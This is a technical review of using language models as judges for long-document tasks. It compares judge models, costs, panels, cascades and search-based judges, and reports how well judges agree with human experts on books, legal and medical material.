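For models that charge more for long prompts, excerpts can be cheaper even when they are much longer than the limit in the table. On Claude Haiku 5.5, where the whole source triggers the higher price, the 200 calls cost $1.89 with the cached source and $0.39 with a new excerpt containing 11% of the source in each call.

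## Choosing the judge model and dividing the work

The Hosho tests showed that a cheap judge with the source does better than an expensive one without it. Once every judge has the source, the choice of model matters. A team can use a large general model, a small one or a decision model. It can also have several judges vote, pass doubtful cases from a cheap judge to an expensive one, or let the judge search the source in several steps.

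### Large, small and specialised judges

*To Jev or Not to Jev* is one of the few recent papers to test all three kinds of model on long inputs. The judges had to pick the better response in each of 243 pairs from LongRewardBench, a benchmark of long-document tasks, with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage they got right, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All (243) |
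|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 88.9 | 70.8 |
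| d1-ultra | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 45.9 |

The columns for each length leave out 27 pairs, mostly long ones, that were too long for another model in the test.

The best decision models, Jev and Perplexity's pplx-decider, scored level with Haiku and Opus but 10.5 points below GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The 95% interval for that gap is 5.8 to 15.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two models, including d1-ultra, had context windows too small for most of the longest items. Decision models aren't always small; pplx-decider, for example, has 27 billion parameters. Jev's size is not public.

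The samples are too small to show how accuracy changes with length. Even counting the omitted pairs, there are only 51 pairs at 32,000 tokens and 17 at 64,000. With 17 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 22 points. Jev's apparent recovery at 64,000 tokens is based on seven correct answers out of nine.

The labels are another reason for caution, because they don't come from people. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from existing long-document datasets. They had various models write responses and scored each response automatically against the dataset's answer, using ROUGE for summaries. To get worse responses, they removed the documents that contained the answer, cut off part of the source or added thousands of tokens of distracting text. The preferred response typically scored 40% to 80% higher than the other.

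A summary written from half a source probably leaves a lot out, so these pairs may test for omissions more than for invented facts. A judge can also lose a point for preferring a correct summary that got a lower ROUGE score because of its wording. This might help explain why Opus did so poorly on these pairs after getting 94.7% on JudgeBench, which uses pairs of short responses where only one is correct.

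Only 540 of the benchmark's 1,000 pairs involve summaries, questions about documents or citations. The rest cover safety, code, maths and learning from examples. The tasks are also spread unevenly across lengths, with 107 of the 140 safety items in the 4,000-token group, so differences in overall results between lengths may partly be due to the mix of tasks.

On short texts, decision models often do as well as general models. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and an earlier pplx-decider with three low-priced language models on nine sets of human-labelled texts. Each decision model was significantly worse in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, while the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when checking answers against supplied evidence, but fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert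 knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles. These results suggest that Jev should be able to check the monthly rent in a lease, but might be less reliable at working out the total arrears from several letters.

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and one request can cover a whole rubric. If it accepted a 150,000-token source, grading the 20 summaries on all ten criteria would cost about 13 cents, compared with $3.00 for Opus with caching. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer but no rationale, so anyone checking a verdict has to find the evidence themselves. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, also warns that Jev handles large inputs and distracting text less well.

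A strong model can also write one reference answer for a decision model to compare with every output. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested this on short questions with a single right answer, where the judge had to find a correct response among 16. With a reference from GPT-5.6, the 14 decision models found one on 87% to 93% of the questions. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 91% when it judged the responses itself, at about 16 times the cost of using Jev with a reference. A reference can make judging less accurate when there are many good answers, as with the news summaries in the Hosho tests. On tasks with precise formatting instructions, the small decision model Kev-4B scored 50% with a checklist and 28% with a reference.

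### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning helps most when the judge has to work out the right answer itself. These are the accuracies of GPT-5.6 in *To Jev or Not to Jev*.

| Test | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a correct response among 16 | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| JudgeBench, correct against wrong answers | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench 2, best of four responses | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| LLMBar, following instructions | 87.8% | 89.6% |
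| LongRewardBench | 81.3% | 82.7% |

The gain on LongRewardBench is about three pairs out of 243. The correlation between the model's scores and human ratings of helpfulness was 0.43 with or without reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their comparison at high effort and reached the same main conclusions.

On JudgeBench, reasoning roughly doubled the cost, from $3.29 to $6.76 per 1,000 judgments. It may be better to use reasoning only for criteria that involve a calculation or evidence from several places. A test on 51 or 17 long items is too small to rule out a larger benefit for those criteria.

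### One call or several

Separate calls for each criterion cost only a little more once the source is cached, so the choice depends mainly on accuracy. The usual argument for separating them is the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality affects the marks for others. For example, a well-written summary may get a higher mark for faithfulness than it deserves. Psychologists documented this in human graders long ago, and several studies have found related effects in language models.

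Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language-model judges both with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric at once. The choice changed individual figures but none of their main conclusions. However, their texts were short. With a long source, a judge that answers ten questions at once has to find ten sets of evidence, and no published test seems to have measured how much harder that is.

Breaking an overall verdict into smaller questions is a separate decision, since all the questions can go in one call. Doing so seems to help weaker judges more. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, yes/no checklists raised the LLMBar accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points. For the five strongest, the checklists produced only one significant gain across all the tests. They covered general qualities such as correctness and completeness, so this doesn't show that a strong judge can check a 30-claim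 summary all at once. In FACTS Grounding, sentence-by-sentence labels helped one judge and hurt another.

Putting several outputs in one call looks riskier on long sources. Tang and colleagues asked models to rank two, three or four responses to the same long context. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.1%, 14.4% and 8.6%, while guessing would produce a fully correct order 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and some of its errors may have been answers in the wrong format. Current models could do much better, but a team should test them before relying on a single ranking call.

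Scoring each output in its own call can produce many ties. When judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* scored 16 responses from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 shared the top score, depending on the judge. When Opus scored from 1 to 100 instead, its top-ranked response was correct for 91% of the prompts, up from 67%.

### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority verdict will be right 97% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, and the second and third judges will be a waste of money. The accuracy of real panels falls between these two figures.

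Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average error of n judges is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of one judge, whereas for independent judges it would be 1/n. The panel is therefore worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles checking a claim against a one-sentence source. Each item had labels from 100 people. On the main dataset, the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same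 accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

Across three datasets, the best single judge matched the panel once and beat it twice, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge required human labels, and the best judge was not the same model each time. Without labels, a panel protects against choosing a bad judge.

The most capable models seem to share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of short responses. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

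Using models from different companies didn't help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Mixing strong models with small open ones made the panel more independent. An 11-model mixture was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right only 91.5% of the time because the added models were weaker. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the same mixture was the most accurate panel.

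Results on model families also differ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

Correlated errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each grade the same 100 pairs, the sample is still 100 pairs, not 1,000 independent results. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted pairs found none.

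A panel of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon would cost about $26 for the 200 calls with caching, compared with $9.12 for Opus alone.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose judges for each item based on features of the text, rather than using the same panel throughout. They trained a small program for each judge to predict when that judge's score would be close to a human score. The features include the length, readability and topic of the source and output, and how much the summary compresses the source. The system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

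On one task, checking whether answers were grounded in retrieved text, the system's rank correlation with human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a fixed panel with weights fitted to human scores, 0.63 for the best single judge, and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. Most of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from using human labels to weight the judges, which is simpler than choosing judges for each item. Juries of five to eight judges worked best, so the method is expensive for long sources. The predictors also transferred only partly to new subjects, so a team would probably need labels from its own documents.

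### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every output. The team sets a confidence threshold, such as 90%, accepts the verdicts above it, and passes the rest to a stronger judge.

Li, Miao and colleagues tested this with Jev first and GPT-6 Astra second. On 1,610 short pairs, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On 570 pairs from two new, harder sets, it sent 74% to GPT-6, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the cost.

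With a long source, the saving also depends on caching. Suppose Haiku 5.5 grades the 200 verdicts in the worked example and passes a share e of them to Opus 5.5. Haiku costs $1.89 with caching. Opus then has to store its own copy of the source, because it can't use Haiku's, and each call it handles costs about 4.2 cents. The total is

$1.89 + $0.72 + $8.40 × e

Writing the source to Opus's cache costs 72 cents more than reading it from there. The table compares this with 200 calls that each have a different 150,000-token source, so caching can't help them.

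| Share passed to Opus | One shared source, cached | 200 different sources |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.45 | $27.54 |
| 31% | $5.21 | $53.24 |
| 74% | $8.83 | $105.88 |
| 100% | $11.01 | $137.70 |
| Opus alone | $9.12 | $122.40 |

With a shared source, the cascade saves money only if Haiku passes less than about 77% of the verdicts to Opus. Even below that threshold, it can cost more than using Opus alone with the whole rubric in each call. At 31%, the 62 doubtful verdicts would cost $3.32 in separate Opus calls, while Opus can answer all 200 questions for $3.00 with whole-rubric calls. Cascades make more sense when each source gets only one or two calls.

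A cascade also needs a first judge that can identify the items it is likely to get wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that a first judge with near-chance accuracy passes 90% to 100% of items to the next judge, which cancels the saving. Jev scored 61% on the 32,000-token items in LongRewardBench, where chance is 50%, so a cascade that starts with Jev may pass most long items to the next judge. There seem to be no published tests of cascades on long sources.

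A cascade, which passes some cases from a first judge to a stronger one, improves accuracy only if the stronger judge is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Even with the best possible thresholds, cascades with these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. On LongRewardBench, Haiku and Opus had about the same accuracy, so passing cases from one to the other might achieve little.

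Thresholds for sending items to a stronger judge don't always work on new material. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a cascade from pplx-decider to Opus matched Opus's accuracy on LLMBar while sending it only 17% of items. On RewardBench 2, the threshold chosen for Jev sent no items to Opus, so accuracy stayed at 82.0%, compared with 90.5% for Opus. Li, Miao and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 items from the actual workload and choosing a threshold that keeps enough accuracy even under a pessimistic estimate. In their simulations, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

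### Judges that search the source

An agent judge can search the source in steps, so it doesn't have to read the whole source or rely on one set of retrieved passages. In a court file, for example, it can search for a missed payment, find a letter that mentions an earlier agreement, and then look for that agreement. You et al. describe this as a loop in which the judge chooses an action, receives a result, updates its notes and either continues or gives a verdict. Asking the same model for its overall score several times under different names doesn't make it an agent judge, because no call checks anything new.

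Using an agent that searches the source documents suits claims whose evidence is scattered, and sources that don't fit in the context window. The agent can also use tools, for example to add up a column of payments. It can miss a passage if it searches for the wrong words. To confirm that something is absent, such as a break clause in a lease, it has to decide when it has searched enough.

The same decision makes the cost hard to predict. According to You et al., the number of steps may be fixed in advance or depend on what the judge finds. Each step normally resends the results of the earlier ones, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, ten steps process 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275,000 input tokens, more than the 150,000-token source, and twenty steps process 1,050,000.

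With caching on Opus 5.5, the input for those two searches would cost about 30 and 69 cents. Reading the whole source costs about 4 cents per call from the cache, or about 61 cents in a single uncached call. When there are many questions about one source, reading it from the cache is therefore cheaper than running a search for each question. For one question about a source that no other call will use, a short search is cheaper than reading everything. Limiting the number of steps limits the cost, but the agent may reach the limit before finding the evidence.

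It isn't clear how much the extra steps improve accuracy. You et al. compared five agent judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measured preferences between responses, so they didn't directly test how well the judges found evidence.

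## How well judges agree with people on long documents

Human labels can be wrong when a text is long or subtle, so a judge can lose points for a correct judgment, or score well by missing the same errors as the annotators.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, collected 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories average only 767 words. Three paid annotators marked every sentence of each summary as faithful or unfaithful, and a summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence as unfaithful. By this rule, 35 summaries failed. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 (using the version for more than two annotators).

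Three of the researchers then labelled the summaries themselves. All three agreed on only 46% of the labels before settling their disagreements by discussion. A new group of annotators also labelled the summaries after reading possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. Merging the genuine errors from all three groups brought the number of flawed summaries to 60, so the original annotators had missed 25 of them.

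In one story, a man turns down the heroine and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught the error. The suggestions also misled them, and they rejected 42% of the summaries that turned out to be accurate.

Incomplete labels can make a judge look as good as an expert. The best automatic method, in which GPT-4 checked each summary claim by claim, had a balanced accuracy of 67% against the original labels, and the researchers scored 69%. Against the merged labels, GPT-4 scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The 86% is inflated because the merged labels treat every error the researchers reported as genuine. Still, the researchers caught 43 of the 60 flawed summaries, while GPT-4 caught 35 and also marked 28% of the sound ones as flawed.

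Ratings also depend on who the annotators are. In a pilot, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, while workers from Upwork, another freelance platform, passed 64%.

People seem to disagree most about the unsupported claims that a judge is supposed to catch. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked statements against a patient's health record. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims written by a language model and 73.3% of those written by people. Agreement was 66% to 89% on the label "supported", but only 31% to 51% on the other labels.

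Some of this disagreement is legitimate. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) gives the example of a story that hints at an alien abduction without confirming it. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a summary that mentions aliens is faithful. Similarly, if a lease says the landlord may not "unreasonably refuse" consent to sublet, one lawyer might accept "the tenant may sublet" as a faithful summary and another might reject it. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) proposes setting such cases aside before grading the rest.

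When experts disagree, a judge's agreement rate depends on how researchers combine the experts' labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority 51% of the time.

A judge can also be more accurate than ordinary annotators. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labelled 522 summaries of customer conversations. On almost every measure, a GPT-4o judge agreed with the auditor more closely than the majority vote of three rounds of human annotation did. These conversations are much shorter than a court file, and the comparison assumes that the auditor's labels are correct.

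Checking long sources by hand is also slow. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians graded summaries of patients' notes. The notes had a median length of about 5,100 tokens, and reading them and grading one summary took about ten minutes. At that speed, a 150,000-token source would take about five hours.

Researchers therefore look for ways to avoid having annotators read long documents. When Dou and colleagues tested how well models extract key facts about a legal case, their annotators worked from case summaries averaging 1,130 words rather than the case files. Such labels can show whether a model recognises a key fact, but not whether it can find one in 100,000 tokens.

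### Checking claims against whole books

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a recent book for pleasure, so that they would not have to read one for the task. Five models summarised 26 books, averaging 121,000 tokens each, and the readers labelled 3,158 claims from the summaries. Labelling the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, and the whole project cost $5,200. For two of the books, a second reader labelled 115 of the claims. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.62.

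The judge was tested on 723 claims about seven books, each under 125,000 tokens. Readers had labeled 69 of these claims unfaithful. The test excluded claims that readers thought were partly supported or impossible to verify. The judge received one claim at a time, with varying amounts of evidence. Kim and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and reported it separately for faithful and unfaithful claims.

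| What the judge saw besides the claim | Judge | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 |
| Retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 |
| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 |

GPT-4 Turbo without evidence scored slightly below 0.174, the score a judge would get by calling every claim unfaithful. Even the readers' own quotations helped little, probably because a short quotation often doesn't show who "she" is or what happened before. About half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute. For example, in one summary a character confronts the woman who stole her daughter's manuscript. This confrontation never happens, but a judge can't establish that from any single passage.

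Kim and colleagues concluded that Claude 3 Opus was too unreliable to use as a judge. Its F1 was 0.582 on unfaithful claims and 0.955 on faithful ones, which implies that it caught about 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 31 of the 654 faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 77%, better than the 50% expected from chance. But it would have missed about four in ten unfaithful claims, and more than 40% of the claims it flagged would have been faithful.

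These models are now old. Metropolitansky and Larson (*VeriTrail*, 2025) repeated the task with slightly newer ones. They wrote new summaries of 22 books, which averaged 118,000 tokens each, and extracted 734 claims from the summaries. The table shows how the main methods performed.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 58.2% | 17.7% | 98.7% |
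| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 60.8% | 31.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o, 15 retrieved passages | 76.5% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stops after one rejection | 84.6% | 86.5% | 82.8% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stops after three rejections | 83.6% | 70.8% | 96.4% |

A model summarised pieces of the book and then merged those summaries in stages. VeriTrail checks a claim in the final summary by working back through those stages. It looks for relevant sentences in the texts that went into the final summary and gives an interim verdict. It then does the same with the texts used to make those, until it reaches the book or has rejected the claim a set number of times in a row. This only works if the team has kept the intermediate summaries.

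The two VeriTrail settings have nearly the same balanced accuracy but would suit different teams. When the method stops after one rejection, it catches more errors, but only 44% of the claims it rejects are unsupported. Waiting for three rejections in a row raises that share to 76%.

Retrieval worked much better here than showing the judge the whole book, but on the shorter sources in LongFormFact, showing the judge the whole source worked slightly better than showing it chunks. The comparison isn't clean, because the whole-book judges were different models from the one that read the retrieved passages, and because the team reported retrieval with the number of passages that worked best on the same data. Metropolitansky and Larson counted partly supported claims as errors, while Kim and colleagues had removed them, so the low whole-book scores don't show that models had got worse since Claude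 3 Opus.

*LongNovel* (2026) measures the balanced accuracy of more recent judges at four source lengths. The judge reads part of a novel, or several chapters, and gives a verdict on a whole summary. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors.

| Judge | 16K tokens | 32K | 64K | 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
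| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |

The paper concludes that accuracy falls as the source gets longer, which fits the results for Sonnet 4.5 but not for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which shows no decline. There are only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, so the 95% intervals at 100,000 tokens are wide, at 75% to 90% for Flash and 58% to 76% for Sonnet. A majority vote of Flash, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did no better than Flash alone. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Sonnet's score at 100,000 tokens to 75% but lowered the older DeepSeek-V3's from 67% to 61%.

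These labels are a weaker test than those from Kim and colleagues' readers. Some of the flawed summaries are ordinary model summaries that other models judged to be wrong. The rest are human-written summaries in which a model planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Two people checked 204 of the test summaries, but they saw a flawed summary and a sound one side by side, which is easier than the judge's task.

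Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 48% to 76% at 100,000 tokens, although none of those examples was longer than about 36,000 tokens. The same process produced the training and test errors, so the model may partly have learned to recognise planted errors.

The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, seem to have no published results on book-length sources with human labels. The LongRewardBench results for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 use automatic labels. Current models may well do better than these figures suggest. Recent models are already very accurate on short evidence. In *SciTrue* (2026), which checks scientific claims against a table or figure, a combination of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.2% on 352 pairs. But in *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026), none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding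 of a novel's plot, setting and timeline beyond 64,000 tokens.

### Grading long reports

LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of long outputs, combines six datasets with 1,944 instances and expert labels. Judges usually don't see any source documents, so the benchmark tests how they handle long outputs more than long sources.

The experts had a different task in each dataset:

- DeepResearch Bench has 200 Chinese research reports, which three experts scored from 0 to 100.
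- RealDeepResearch has 640 Chinese and English reports with their original tables, figures and layout. Annotators scored them for structure, presentation and bias.
- SurGE has four surveys of the literature on each of 41 topics, which experts ranked separately for structure and content.
- WritingPreferenceBench has pairs of creative texts in which evaluators chose the better one.
- VerifyBench has long worked answers, which annotators marked as right or wrong.
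- MA has pairs of clinical reviews, which eight graduate students with a medical or biological background compared for insight.

Seven models served as judges, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eight configurations. Each judged outputs with no aid, with a rubric, with a reference, or with both a rubric and a reference. Except on VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of output pairs for which the judge and the experts had the same preference. The table gives averages over the eight configurations.

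| Task | Mean output length in tokens | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 18,013 | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 10,131 | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 28,758 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 28,758 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 3,509 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
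| VerifyBench | 3,053 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 4,764 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

A reference helped most on VerifyBench, where it contains the correct answer and the judge only has to compare. It made almost no difference on RealDeepResearch. This fits the Hosho results, in which a reference helped on factual questions but made judging worse on news summaries. A rubric added 16 points on DeepResearch Bench, probably because the experts had scored those reports on a few named qualities. A rubric lowered accuracy by almost nine points on the content of surveys.

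Individual judges varied even more. On survey structure, GPT-5.2 scored 42% with neither a rubric nor a reference, 72% with only a rubric, 31% with only a reference and 15% with both. Some of the drop may be technical, because long outputs, references and rubrics together sometimes exceeded a model's context window, and Chen and colleagues counted every missing verdict as wrong.

The best combination overall was Qwen3-Max with a reference, at 67.4%, and only 12 of the 32 combinations averaged above 60%. A judge's result can fall below 50% without being worse than guessing, because a tie counts as an error when the judge gives two reports the same score and the experts preferred one. This measure can therefore understate how well a judge ranks reports if it uses only a few different scores. The best judge by rank correlation, which penalizes ties less, was Qwen3-32B with a rubric and without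 reasoning.

Disagreement among the experts also limits how high a judge can score. On DeepResearch Bench, the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time, so a judge with a rubric was about as close to their average as they were to each other. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest little room for improvement on that dataset. VerifyBench's labels are much less open to dispute, so 55% accuracy when the judge isn't given the correct answer is a real weakness.

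Longer outputs weren't always harder to grade. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges with no help. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy was higher in the second-shortest group than in the shortest or longest, and on the creative texts some judges were more accurate on longer outputs.

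Some disagreements arose because the judge lacked subject knowledge. One question asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a feature that Anthropic had recently released. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mainly described an older way of streaming responses. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. The right documentation might have prevented this.

Judges' scores for the quality of whole books also agree only weakly with human scores. *ChangJuan* (2026), which covers book-length Chinese stories, found a Kendall correlation of about 0.25 between Qwen3's scores and human ones. Using summaries and representative excerpts, together with extra training, raised the correlation to 0.34.

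Some judges of reports do check the sources. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues entered several judges in a competition to match human assessors' ranking of report-writing systems (*UNH @ Rag4Reports*). Their best judge used a small entailment model to test whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it. Its Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.56. A judge that used GPT-4o mini and a five-item checklist for each topic scored 0.30, and ranking systems by the length of their reports scored 0.22. The official ranking weighted citations heavily, which favours a judge that checks only those. Students built each judge separately, so the differences may come partly from the models and prompts they chose.

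### Legal and medical experts

In *AppellateGen* (2026), models write appeal judgments, and four legal experts reviewed a random sample of 50 cases. The judge model's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.63 for application of the law. It was only 0.45 for consistency with the facts, the criterion most similar to checking an output against its source. Kappa was 0.452 on whether the earlier decision would be reversed, which is moderate agreement on the usual scale, though the paper calls it substantial.

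*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) shows that when nearly every output gets a similar mark, raw agreement can be high even though agreement corrected for chance is low. Three annotators assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of the reasoning was present, but kappa was only 0.14. When they rated how complete each step was on a five-point scale, 87% of their marks were within one point of each other, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.09.

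The coefficients may be low only because the marks were so similar. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports the same problem with two annotators' ratings of text extracted from court judgments. The model judges in the European Court study matched the human consensus on 96% to 98% of the steps, but a judge that always gave the most common answer might match it about as often.

The judges' scores for completeness correlated with the human consensus at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. On conciseness, Opus was stricter than people by about half a point on average and DeepSeek was more lenient by about half a point, so changing the judge could move a system's score by nearly a point out of five.

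Legal studies often use small samples. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several older open models with one expert on 30 documents. The models' best agreement with the expert was a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, with confidence intervals too wide to rely on. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for writing legal briefs, reported better results for the judge. A qualified author reviewed the ratings that the judge and human experts gave on an argument-completion task, and scored the judge's ratings 4.9 and the experts' between 3.1 and 4.3. These scores are the opinion of one reviewer, whose own team had built the system.

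Medical studies often report higher agreement, especially when each question is narrow. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and eight trained annotators marked 3,864 rubric items about answers based on health records and agreed on 95.4% of them. Agreement was above 91% for every language, task and type of criterion. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, and the 95.4% isn't corrected for chance agreement.

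*MedCaseAgent* (2026) compares judges with clinicians on 30 assessments of case reports about rare diseases, counting two scores as agreeing if they were within two points on a ten-point scale. By that rule, they agreed on 23 of the 30 for factuality, 24 for both coherence and citations, and 26 for omissions. The rule is so generous that two graders picking whole numbers from 6 to 9 at random would agree 88% of the time, more often than the judges and clinicians did on any criterion. The weighted kappa of 0.76 for coherence is better evidence that the judges and clinicians were responding to the same things.

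Good agreement on one criterion is weak evidence of agreement on the others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. The paper recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The gap between 0.77 and 0.45 on the appeal judgments suggests that lawyers should also check each criterion separately.

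### Which figures can be compared

The table lists some of the main results. The figure for Claude 3 Opus is the one calculated above from its F1 scores.

| Study | Task and material | Judge | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | Whole summaries, stories of about 770 words | GPT-4, claim by claim | Balanced accuracy | 65% |
| Kim and colleagues | Single claims, books under 125,000 tokens | Claude 3 Opus | Balanced accuracy | about 77% |
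| Metropolitansky and Larson | Single claims, books of about 118,000 tokens | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Balanced accuracy | 61% |
| *LongNovel* | Whole summaries, novels of about 100,000 tokens | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Balanced accuracy | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs of about 9,250 tokens, usually no source | Qwen3-Max with a reference | Accuracy, mostly on pairs | 67% |
| Tran and colleagues | Ranking of report-writing systems | Small entailment model | Kendall's correlation | 0.56 |
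| *AppellateGen* | Factual consistency of appeal judgments | One LLM judge | Spearman's correlation | 0.45 |
| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Completeness of legal reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Spearman's correlation | 0.33 |
| *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* | Rubric items on answers from health records | GPT-5.4 mini | Raw agreement | 95% |
| *MedCaseAgent* | Factuality of medical case reports | Several LLM judges | Within two points of ten | 77% |

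Balanced accuracy, raw agreement and agreement within two points have different chance levels, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another. The correlations don't show whether a judge is too generous. The 0.56 correlation applies to whole systems, while the other two apply to individual outputs.

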